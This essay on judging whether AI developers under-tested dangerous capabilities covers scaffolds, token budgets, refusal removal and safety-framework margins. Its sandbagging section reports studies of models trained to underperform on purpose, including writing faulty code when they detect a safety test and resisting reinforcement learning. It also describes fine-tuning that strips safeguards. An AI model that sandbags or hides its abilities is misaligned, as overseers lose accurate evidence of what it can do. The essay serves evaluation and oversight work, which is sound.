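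They then split the benchmark, so that the model improved the scaffold on one set of tasks and used it on another. The average on the new tasks was 63.2% both before and after the scaffold was changed. An outsider that spent weeks adjusting a scaffold to the same tasks it reports results on may have gained only many extra attempts at those tasks.

Games gave the opposite result. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed scaffold and 77.5% when it could write its own tools and notes, with the same limit of 2,000 moves per game. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks a model can solve at all, while the games are long and unfamiliar and give the model constant feedback. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer system is probably more like the games than like routine command-line work. If so, a developer shouldn't cite METR's null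 result to justify testing hacking ability in only one plain scaffold.

### Which additions a developer should have tried

Whether an addition was public depends on the date of the test. A scaffold that the company's engineers used every day counts as known, even if the company never published it.

An estimate of the resources needed for testing has to include both money and skilled time, because a test may need much more of one than the other. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks five times each, with 50 million tokens per run. The total is 25 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at a dollar per million. Davidson and colleagues put the computing for GPT-4's training at around $50 million, so a developer of such a model can easily afford the tests. Six months of work by a dozen security specialists is harder to arrange, because such people are scarce and a company can't hire them in the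 week before a release.

Running a scaffold on new tasks shows whether it drew out a general ability or merely fitted the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the puzzle games, describes researchers who built scaffolds while they could see only three of the games. On a version of one game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of theirs. On another game outside the three, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The paper concludes that such gains do not carry over to new games, but this one carried over to one of the two, so anyone rerunning an outsider's scaffold needs to try it on more than one new task.

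If a scaffold or tool contains the answer, success with it is not evidence of the model's ability. ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. Most real cases are less blatant. For example, an expert may have written a list of steps into the scaffold. If the model fails without those steps, the result matters only if the developer's threat model includes experts.

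Finally, the judge has to ask whether the attacker in the developer's own threat model could have built the addition. An attacker has some advantages over a tester. Someone with one target might need only ten runs, for $500, while the tester in the example above pays for 500 runs. An attacker can also rent a tool they couldn't have built.

If the scaffold contained the solution, the judge can set the result aside without going further. If it didn't, and an attacker could have built what the outsiders added, the danger is real even if the developer could not reasonably have tried it.

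The table applies the questions to three common kinds of addition.

| Question | Cheap generic agent | Tenfold token budget | Specialist platform built over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public before the test? | Yes | Yes, anyone can raise a limit | Often only its results, or a paid service |
| Money and skilled time? | A few days of an engineer's time | Up to ten times the tokens, hardly any skilled time | Years of specialist work |
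| Does it transfer? | Yes, it has no particular task in mind | Yes, where the model can check its work | Probably within its own field |
| Solution or human guidance inside? | No | No | Often expert methods, so the judge must look |
| Could the attacker build it? | Almost any attacker | Anyone who can pay for one target | A state, or someone who can rent it |
| Reasonable before release? | Yes | Usually | Usually not |

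A developer has almost no excuse for scoring lower than an outsider who used a simple, generic agent. METR found little difference between competent scaffolds on software tasks, so a large gap on those tasks suggests that the developer's scaffold was faulty. The judge should look for a missing tool, discarded memory or a scoring fault before concluding that the outsider's agent was unusually good.

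Whether a developer should have tested with ten times the budget depends on where it started. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens is cheap, and by 2026 AISI had published plenty of evidence that it matters. Going from 50 million to 500 million would raise the cost in the example from $25,000 to $250,000. A developer could reasonably run only a dozen of the hardest tasks at that budget. Not trying it at all would be harder to defend if the score was still rising at 50 million.

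If outsiders used a specialist platform, such as XBOW's or Google's Project Naptime, which both look for software flaws, the developer can usually say that it could not have built the same thing in time. That defence is weaker if the platform was already on sale, because the developer could have paid its owners to test the model before release, which takes a contract and a few weeks. It is also weaker if the developer's framework names states among the attackers, because a state can fund years of specialist work.

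### The scaffolds nobody tried

Developers object that this standard has no limit, because someone can always write another scaffold. Outsiders have years to look for one that works, while the developer has weeks. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A company with a release date can't test everything if a government institute can't.

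The objection is valid, but a developer can estimate results it hasn't measured. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens, 36% with 2 million and 42% with 4 million. Each doubling adds 6 percentage points. If that continues, three more doublings would take the model to 60% at 32 million tokens, and the developer can compare that figure with its threshold without paying for the runs.

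Task length also helps in judging whether a token budget is large enough. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If one-hour tasks take 2 million tokens, ten-hour tasks should take between 10 and 20 million. A developer that stopped its ten-hour tasks at 5 million would know in advance that failures were very weak evidence that the model couldn't do them.

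Extrapolation has limits. The line must flatten before 100%, and nobody knows beforehand where. If every model fails a task below 30 million tokens, testing at 5 million may reveal nothing about performance at larger budgets. AISI lists predicting the results of large runs from small ones as an open question, and was still developing methods for it in 2026.

A more serious problem is that a budget curve applies to only one scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise the whole curve. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5%, 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% as the reasoning setting was raised. Because the gains were shrinking, a tester who extended that curve would have expected scores to level off not far above 63%, but the model scored nearly 100% in the adapted harness.

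A developer can partly address this by testing several scaffolds that work in different ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside assessment carried out with OpenAI, gives the success rate of the best scaffold on its hardest set of tasks. The spread between scaffolds is also useful. If three quite different scaffolds score within a few points of each other, a fourth will probably not double the score. When scores are forty points apart, the developer has little idea how much more the model can do, and a low score from any one scaffold can't support a rule-out claim.

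## Fine-tuning and models without safeguards

Unlike a scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model itself. When outsiders train a model further and it scores much higher, the training may have stopped it from refusing to use an ability it already had, or may have taught it something new. A developer should normally find existing abilities, but it only has to anticipate new ones if the attackers in its threat model could do the same training.

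### Removing a refusal or teaching a skill

A model that scores zero on a set of virology questions may know the answers and refuse to give them, or it may not know them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to bring out a hidden ability with very little data or computing power, while teaching a new one takes more of both.

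Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest how to distinguish drawing out an ability from supplying it. A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt that supplies the ability isn't reasonable. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Training data can be judged the same way. Forty examples of questions answered without a refusal may contain almost no virology, while 5,000 solved virology problems supply the ability, as the dictionary does.

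Donoway and colleagues measure in bits how much a model learns from training. They call the measure excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer to training example i, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. If the model assigns probability p to the right answer, ℓᵢ is −log₂ p. L is the average number of bits per answer on new questions after training.

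On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses gives each option a probability of 25%, so encoding the correct answer takes 2 bits. Suppose the trained model needs only 0.5 bits. If the number of bits drops to 0.5 after three examples, the model has absorbed 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 bits. That is far too little to hold any virology, so the model must already have had the knowledge. If the number falls steadily over 2,000 examples, the model has absorbed about 1,500 bits, and the training may well have taught it something.

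*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

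A judge will rarely have the training logs needed to calculate EDL, but the number of training examples is a good substitute. If thirty examples raised a score from 10% to 60%, the model almost certainly had the ability already. A result that took more examples is harder to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to restore performance on a multiple-choice test, even though they knew the model had the ability, probably because the answer in each example was only a letter. A quick early gain can also come from the model learning the answer format, but the developer should have fixed format problems too.

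The judge can also test the trained model on tasks whose content did not appear in the training data. If outsiders trained a model on questions about bacteria and it improved just as much on viruses, the training probably brought out a general ability. If it improved only on questions close to the training set, it probably learned or memorised the material during training.

Another check is to give a weaker model the same training. Suppose 50 examples raise the disputed model's score from 15% to 62% and a much weaker model's from 12% to 18%. The examples didn't supply the ability, or the weaker model would have gained more. If 5,000 examples raise both models to about 65%, the training data supplied most of the ability. This check can mislead because a stronger model also learns new material faster, so the judge should also consider the number of examples.

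### Refusals that look like inability

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of it. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. Someone who saw only that score could have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it practice in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

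Refusals can also make a newer model look worse than an older one. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison on a harmless question about a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in patient samples. An expert gave Claude Opus 5's answer 75%, but the more capable Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

Developers use helpful-only models to avoid this problem. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test both the helpful-only version and the released one. The helpful-only version shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the released version shows how well the safeguards work. A developer that tests only the released version can't tell whether the model scored low because it lacks dangerous capabilities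 or because its safeguards blocked them.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes a short case study comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70–75% of a set of harmless chemistry questions correctly. When the team rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models had similar knowledge, but testing only with dangerous requests would have made o1 look far less capable.

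A model labelled "helpful-only" may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some hacking tests of Llama 3.1 as run "without guardrails", although the model kept refusing. They also criticised Anthropic for not defining the "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it used in weapons tests. A judge should therefore ask for the refusal rate even when a developer says it removed the safeguards.

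Testing only the released version of a model misses more of its dangerous capability when the model is larger. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy on harmless questions related to biological weapons by the share of dangerous biology requests it complied with.

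Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. At those two rates, the combined score of a model with 55% accuracy would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, and that of a model with 85% accuracy from about 0.04 to 0.81. The scores with safeguards are almost the same, so tests of the released models would barely show how much more accurate the larger one is.

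The Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern, but two families don't establish a general rule. The combined score is also only a proxy. A model that answers harmless questions well may do worse on dangerous ones, and the score would then exaggerate the danger.

### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

To test how well elicitation works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with it.

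The experiments covered programming, mathematics, finding bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. A model trained on one area of mathematics also regained its ability in the others, even when each area had its own password.

Poor examples were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the scores often stayed well below what the models could do with the password, however many examples they used. They note that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with examples from an earlier Claude. The finding is a problem for any developer testing an ability beyond what people can demonstrate.

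Testers who lack good examples but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This often recovered the hidden ability, but it worked badly in mathematics when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer, because there were hardly any successes to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of techniques on password-locked models and on a harder type, in which a further defence disrupts the model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. When the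 models had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. A developer that had tried only prompts would therefore have weak grounds for saying that a model could not write dangerous software.

Le and colleagues then showed that a different form of steering can work. On eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. It recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on another. It also recovered code-writing ability in some models that Le and colleagues had built, but it failed completely against the defence that disrupts internal activity.

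These dates matter when judging a developer. A tester who ignored steering in early 2026 could cite the best published comparison as a defense, but that defense is weaker for tests run in December. Leaving out fine-tuning was already hard to defend in 2024. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still called fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability.

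### Models that underperform on purpose

Removing refusals won't help if a model sandbags, attempting every task but deliberately doing it badly. Redwood Research's work on elicitation distinguishes prompting a helpful-only model (one with refusals removed) from fine-tuning for a specific task. A helpful-only model is more convenient because a developer can use the same one for many tests, but recent experiments suggest that it isn't enough against sandbagging.

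Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team build five models, two of them designed to underperform on certain tests, and had another team try to find those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones.

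Training with a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training on other tasks where they weren't holding back. So a model may still have an ability even if an outsider's training fails to raise its scores on held-out tasks.

The single example sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, and the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Getting a model's full score is therefore easier than proving that it was holding back. Someone judging a developer's test usually needs only the full score, because the developer underestimated the model whether or not it was holding back. But people had trained these models to sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it might be harder to get the full score from a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

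A model can also defeat reinforcement learning on purpose, by never trying the approach that the training would reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained a model to write faulty code whenever it saw signs of a safety test. Its code normally passed about 65% of the checks, but about 20% when those signs were present. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score. Fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored the ability after about 100 training steps.

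In a related biology test, reinforcement learning improved the original model, while the locked version got worse on questions marked as part of a test. Without the original model's result for comparison, the locked version's flat or falling score could have meant that the training was badly set up. A developer that reports no gain from reinforcement learning should therefore show that the same training improves a comparable model.

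Jang and colleagues had to train their models to resist, and simple monitoring could detect the resistance. They also found that leading models, when told enough about their training, sometimes reason about holding back but rarely act on that reasoning. In late 2026, a developer can reasonably treat holding back as a risk to check for, and checking takes little effort if the developer has good examples of the task.

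### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals to protect gpt-oss, because anyone with the weights could train the model to stop refusing. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker would have technical expertise, specialist data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are probably better than most attackers'.

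OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a model it had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Across four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

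Training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

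The model improved less at hacking than at biology, partly because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped with only about 4% of them. OpenAI thought the remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as giving up too soon or managing time badly, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

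OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that existing open models nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. That comparison measures how much danger the release added, which can be small even when the total danger is large.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. For example, it added training on faulty protocols, the biology task on which its models did worst compared with experts. METR considered five of the urgent recommendations fulfilled and the sixth partly addressed. The sixth asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them.

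That omission makes the conclusion hard to check. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below the threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the argument depended heavily on the fourth. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those it could carry out in 14 business days.

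The training might have failed if the model had resisted it, a weakness that Jang and colleagues demonstrated. The biology scores rose substantially, so gpt-oss was not fully resisting the biology training. The flat hacking scores are harder to interpret, but training on successful solutions didn't raise them either, and resistance to reinforcement learning shouldn't block that kind of training.

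OpenAI's test was far more thorough than testing only the released version, and it makes later criticism easier to judge. If a university group spent $50,000 on fine-tuning and got results well above o3's, OpenAI's worst-case estimate would have been too low. A company that spent $50 million would have had more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. METR's review also left out such cases, for example a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the new weights.

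### When a fine-tuned result counts against the developer

What people can do to a model after its release largely determines whether its developer should have run a similar test. The table applies to cases where the developer's own tests missed the ability. The developer may also have broken a promise, depending on the promise's wording in force at the time.

| Form of release | What an attacker can do | If outsiders removed refusals | If outsiders taught a new ability |
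|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Any training they can afford | Counts against the developer | Counts if the attackers in its threat model could get the same data, skill and computing |
| Fine-tuning as a service | Training that gets past the developer's checks | Counts | Counts if the service allowed that kind and amount of training |
| Closed model | Prompts, including ones that get round refusals | Counts if the developer tested only a version that refused | Usually doesn't count |
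| Closed model whose weights someone might steal | The same training as with open weights, for the thief | Counts | Counts if likely thieves could do the same training |

The standard is strictest for open weights because the developer can't withdraw them. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering often takes much more fine-tuning to undo than safeguards added later. But in AISI's tests of models that work with proteins, the protection was not always durable. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore measure how much training it takes to restore the dangerous ability, and compare that with how much an attacker could do.

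A fine-tuning service gives users some power to change how a model behaves. Bowen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, but that its published tests covered only the version with safeguards. A developer that sells fine-tuning can't dismiss it as an exotic method when outsiders use it. The developer can reasonably object if they used ten times more training data than the service accepts.

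Outsiders can usually fine-tune a closed model only if the developer gives them special access. Their result then shows what a thief or a dishonest employee might achieve, but is weak evidence of what ordinary users could do. It counts against a developer whose threat model includes theft, especially by states. Leaving fine-tuning out of the developer's tests is easier to defend if the developer had good evidence that its security would stop such thieves.

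### When outsiders can't get the same model

Developers can test a helpful-only version of a model, but most outsiders can use only the released one. Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that independent testers, including METR and the British government's AI institute, mainly assessed models with their safeguards on. Those outsiders can't use the newer steering methods either, because the methods require access to the model's weights, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges.

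An outsider's result may understate what the model can do if the released model refuses some tasks. Suppose a developer reports that its helpful-only model solved 30% of a set of tasks. An outsider tests the released model, which refuses a fifth of the tasks but solves 50% of the full set. That is 62.5% of the tasks it attempted, and it might have solved some of the others. Because the outsider got a higher score despite the refusals, the result is stronger evidence that the developer didn't test hard enough.

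If the outsider scores only 25%, that doesn't confirm the developer's result, because the model may have refused questions it could have answered. A helpful-only version would avoid this problem, but it may give worse answers. Dombrowski and colleagues found that some ways of removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. A judge should therefore check that the developer's helpful-only model does as well as the released one on ordinary tasks, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

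Some outsiders now get better access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It found that an early variant, with only the separate safety filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Testing these variants let SecureBio see both what the model was able to do and which layer of protection was stopping it, which it could not have distinguished by testing only the public product.

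When outsiders lack that access, the developer can run the outsiders' prompts, scaffold and scoring on its own helpful-only model. This should take days rather than months, and the developer can share the result without giving anyone the unprotected model. A developer that calls an outside result misleading but won't run this test is leaving out the evidence that could best support its claim.

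## Improvements after release and the margin a developer should leave

Outsiders often publish results months after a model's release. By then tokens may be cheaper, scaffolds are usually better, and other teams have published methods that worked. A developer can expect methods to improve, even though it can't test with ones nobody has invented, and several developers have promised to allow for that improvement. A late result can therefore show that a developer left too small a margin for later improvements, even if its tests were as good as any at the time.

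### Dating each part of the method

The judge should split the outsider's method into techniques and date each one. A technique was known if someone had published it, or the developer was already using it, early enough to try before release. It was foreseeable if it continued a visible trend, such as token budgets growing as prices fall, or if it completed work that was already clearly going well. A technique that was neither known nor foreseeable was a surprise.

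Suppose a developer releases a model in March and reports that it solves 35% of a set of hacking tasks. In September an outsider gets 70%. The judge reruns the March test and adds the outsider's changes one at a time, oldest first. Letting the model retry after an error message, a technique in use for years, raises the score to 50%. Quadrupling the token budget, which falling prices have made affordable, raises it to 56%. A training method published in July raises it to 70%. The developer should have found the first 15 points in its own testing and covered the next 6 in its allowance for progress, but it could not have planned for the last 14.

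The hardest part is judging whether a gain was foreseeable, because a method that worked looks obvious afterwards. The best evidence is what people wrote before the release, including the developer's own forecasts. An early paper with promising results is weak evidence by itself. Suppose ten such papers came out in the six months before release, and one of the methods later worked very well. Nobody could have known which one it would be, but a forecaster could have expected one of the ten to succeed. The developer isn't at fault for not testing that method, though it should have left room for a gain of that size.

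What counts against the developer depends on which promise it made.

| Promise | Known technique | Foreseeable technique | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test well before release | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| To leave room for progress | Counts | Counts if the room was too small | Doesn't count |
| To watch for new methods and retest | Counts | Counts if the developer didn't retest once the method was public | Counts on the same condition |

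### Anthropic's former allowance for progress

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February 2026, contained the most explicit promise to leave a margin for later improvements. Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Those enhancements include fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds. In the example above, the larger token budget would count against Anthropic, but the July training method would not. A foreseeable method that relied on confidential data wouldn't count against Anthropic either, because it wouldn't be widely accessible.

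Anthropic said in a footnote that it included headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, "in the months following testing". So a later fine-tuning result could count against the company even if its test was good when it was run. Anthropic also wrote that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

Anthropic had to forecast informally how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. A new round was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of elicitation gains. Anthropic counted those gains in calendar time because it had no way to measure them. This rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a better scaffold could in principle lead to a retest of a model already on sale.

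These rules still covered Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They can fairly be read as requiring Anthropic to allow for the progress it could foresee until about August, when the next round would have been due. If an outsider got a much higher score in June with a scaffold that followed an obvious trend, that would be a reason to ask for Anthropic's forecast. The same result in December would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

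Version 3.4, of July 2026, has no retesting trigger, no clause about surprising advances and no required forecasts. It does require Anthropic to produce Risk Reports every three to six months that cover all its publicly deployed models and include evaluation results for each. The company must also outline how it will keep monitoring the risks. It could meet both requirements without rerunning an old model's tests with new methods.

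### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, of May 2024, included a margin in its plan for "early warning evaluations", which a model would pass some time before it reached a dangerous level. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a footnote, the company had to be confident that a model would pass the evaluations before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the dangerous level.

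The testing schedule was clear enough for an outsider to check, but *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out that it was an aim and not a commitment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) introduced an "alert threshold" that the company could adjust if rapid progress made its safety buffer too small. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the buffer, but its section on risk assessment does not specify the buffer's size or a fixed interval between tests. The company makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The buffer has to cover any progress made before the next test, so without a fixed interval, outsiders cannot work out whether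 it is large enough.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company's response may include updating the threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but anyone judging the company's testing should ask for the evidence behind any increase.

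In the 2026 framework, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing risk, which is the problem behind most outside demonstrations. It says its evaluations therefore need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

### OpenAI's lower bound and the European updates

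OpenAI's 2026 legal framework still describes a one-time elicitation as a lower bound. This is a good warning, but it doesn't give the size of the error. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. A developer can get closer to an upper bound by adding an explicit margin to the lower one.

In its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promises to monitor changes in elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". This could mean retesting models it has already released, or only improving the tests for the next one. It probably means the latter, because the framework covers new or updated deployments and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, and these don't include an outsider building a better scaffold.

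For released models, OpenAI's legal framework is stronger. The European Code of Practice requires companies to keep their model reports up to date. In its framework, OpenAI says that if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that a model's risks are acceptable, it will carry out a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate. A credible outside demonstration that disproves a rule-out claim would provide those grounds, even if the method was new. If OpenAI ignored the result, it would break this promise even if it had done nothing wrong before release.

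OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the exemption for an upcoming release could apply quite often. The exemptions apply only to this routine check, so a serious outside result should still lead to a review.

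According to the same document, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning may stop holding. This record can help a judge decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen a later improvement. If it lists better scaffolds, OpenAI can't later say that a better scaffold was unexpected.

| Forward-looking promise | Status in the 2026 texts |
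|---|---|
| Anthropic: retest after fourfold effective compute or six months of elicitation gains | Gone; Risk Reports return to public models every three to six months |
| Anthropic: headroom for unsurprising advances, and forecasts | Gone |
| Google DeepMind: test every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning | No fixed interval in the risk-assessment section |
| Google DeepMind: safety buffer below the dangerous level | Survives, without a stated size |
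| OpenAI: one-time elicitation is a lower bound | Survives in the legal framework |
| OpenAI: monitor new techniques and reassess | Not in the legal framework; OpenAI was rewriting the voluntary one in August 2026 |
| European Code: update model reports | In force for companies that signed |

### Calculating the margin

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and the developer has set 60% as the score at which it must add safeguards. If better elicitation adds about 4 percentage points a month and the next test is six months away, the expected score by then is 40 + 6 × 4 = 64%. The 20-point margin is too small, because the model will probably reach 60% after five months, a month before the next test.

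If 60% is the dangerous level, the developer needs a margin of 24 points to cover the expected gain. It can accept only models that score 36% or less today, or it can test sooner. Google DeepMind's method works back from the dangerous level by the same margin, so its early warning has to go off at 36%.

The developer also has to allow for error. With 100 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The monthly gain is a forecast, so suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 points. For 95% confidence that the score will stay below the alarm, the developer needs a margin of

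g × t + 1.645 × √(s² + (σ × t)²),

where g is the expected monthly gain, t the number of months to the next test, s the standard error of today's score and σ the uncertainty in the monthly gain. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

| Months to next test | Expected score | Margin needed, in points | Chance of passing the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 41 | 65% |
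| 4 | 56% | 29 | 30% |
| 3 | 52% | 23 | 11% |
| 2 | 48% | 17 | 2% |

The model has a 20-point margin, so the developer should test again in a little under two and a half months. More tasks would reduce the error in today's score, but the uncertainty about future gains grows each month the developer waits.

The calculation also assumes that today's score is the best anyone could get today. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Code, includes an allowance for under-elicitation as well as one for later improvement. It suggests basing the under-elicitation allowance on past experience. If outsiders have typically got 5 points more than the developer on release day, the developer should add 5 points to the margin it leaves for later improvements.

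### How well anyone can forecast the gains

Anthropic's experience with margins is discouraging. Its first policy required a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its new policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts.

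A sixfold buffer might also have been too small. On some benchmarks, a tester could have used up the whole buffer by leaving out any one of the additions in the table from Davidson and colleagues.

Forecasts of capability gains can be far off when the rate of progress changes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, while a developer that had assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected a factor of 1.8. These figures compare successive models, so they overstate what better elicitation adds to any one model.

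METR's other finding, that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, affects the starting point of the calculation. As models improve, tests need longer and harder tasks, so a developer can run fewer of them. With 25 tasks instead of 100, the standard error in the example doubles to about 9.8 points. The margin needed for a two-month wait then rises from 17 points to 25, which is more than the model has.

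Steady gains are easier to forecast than jumps. A developer can extend its curve of score against token budget to estimate what cheaper tokens will add. But no monthly trend would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's jump on the puzzle games when the harness changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a scaffold in the next six months that raises the score by 30 points. The expected gain is 3 points, but widening the margin by 3 points would barely help if the scaffold appeared.

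A margin works best for gradual improvement, so to handle jumps the developer also has to watch what others publish and retest quickly. Anthropic's old policy needed both parts. It excused the company for not foreseeing a surprising advance, which was fair, but once the advance was public, the next round of tests would have had to take it into account.

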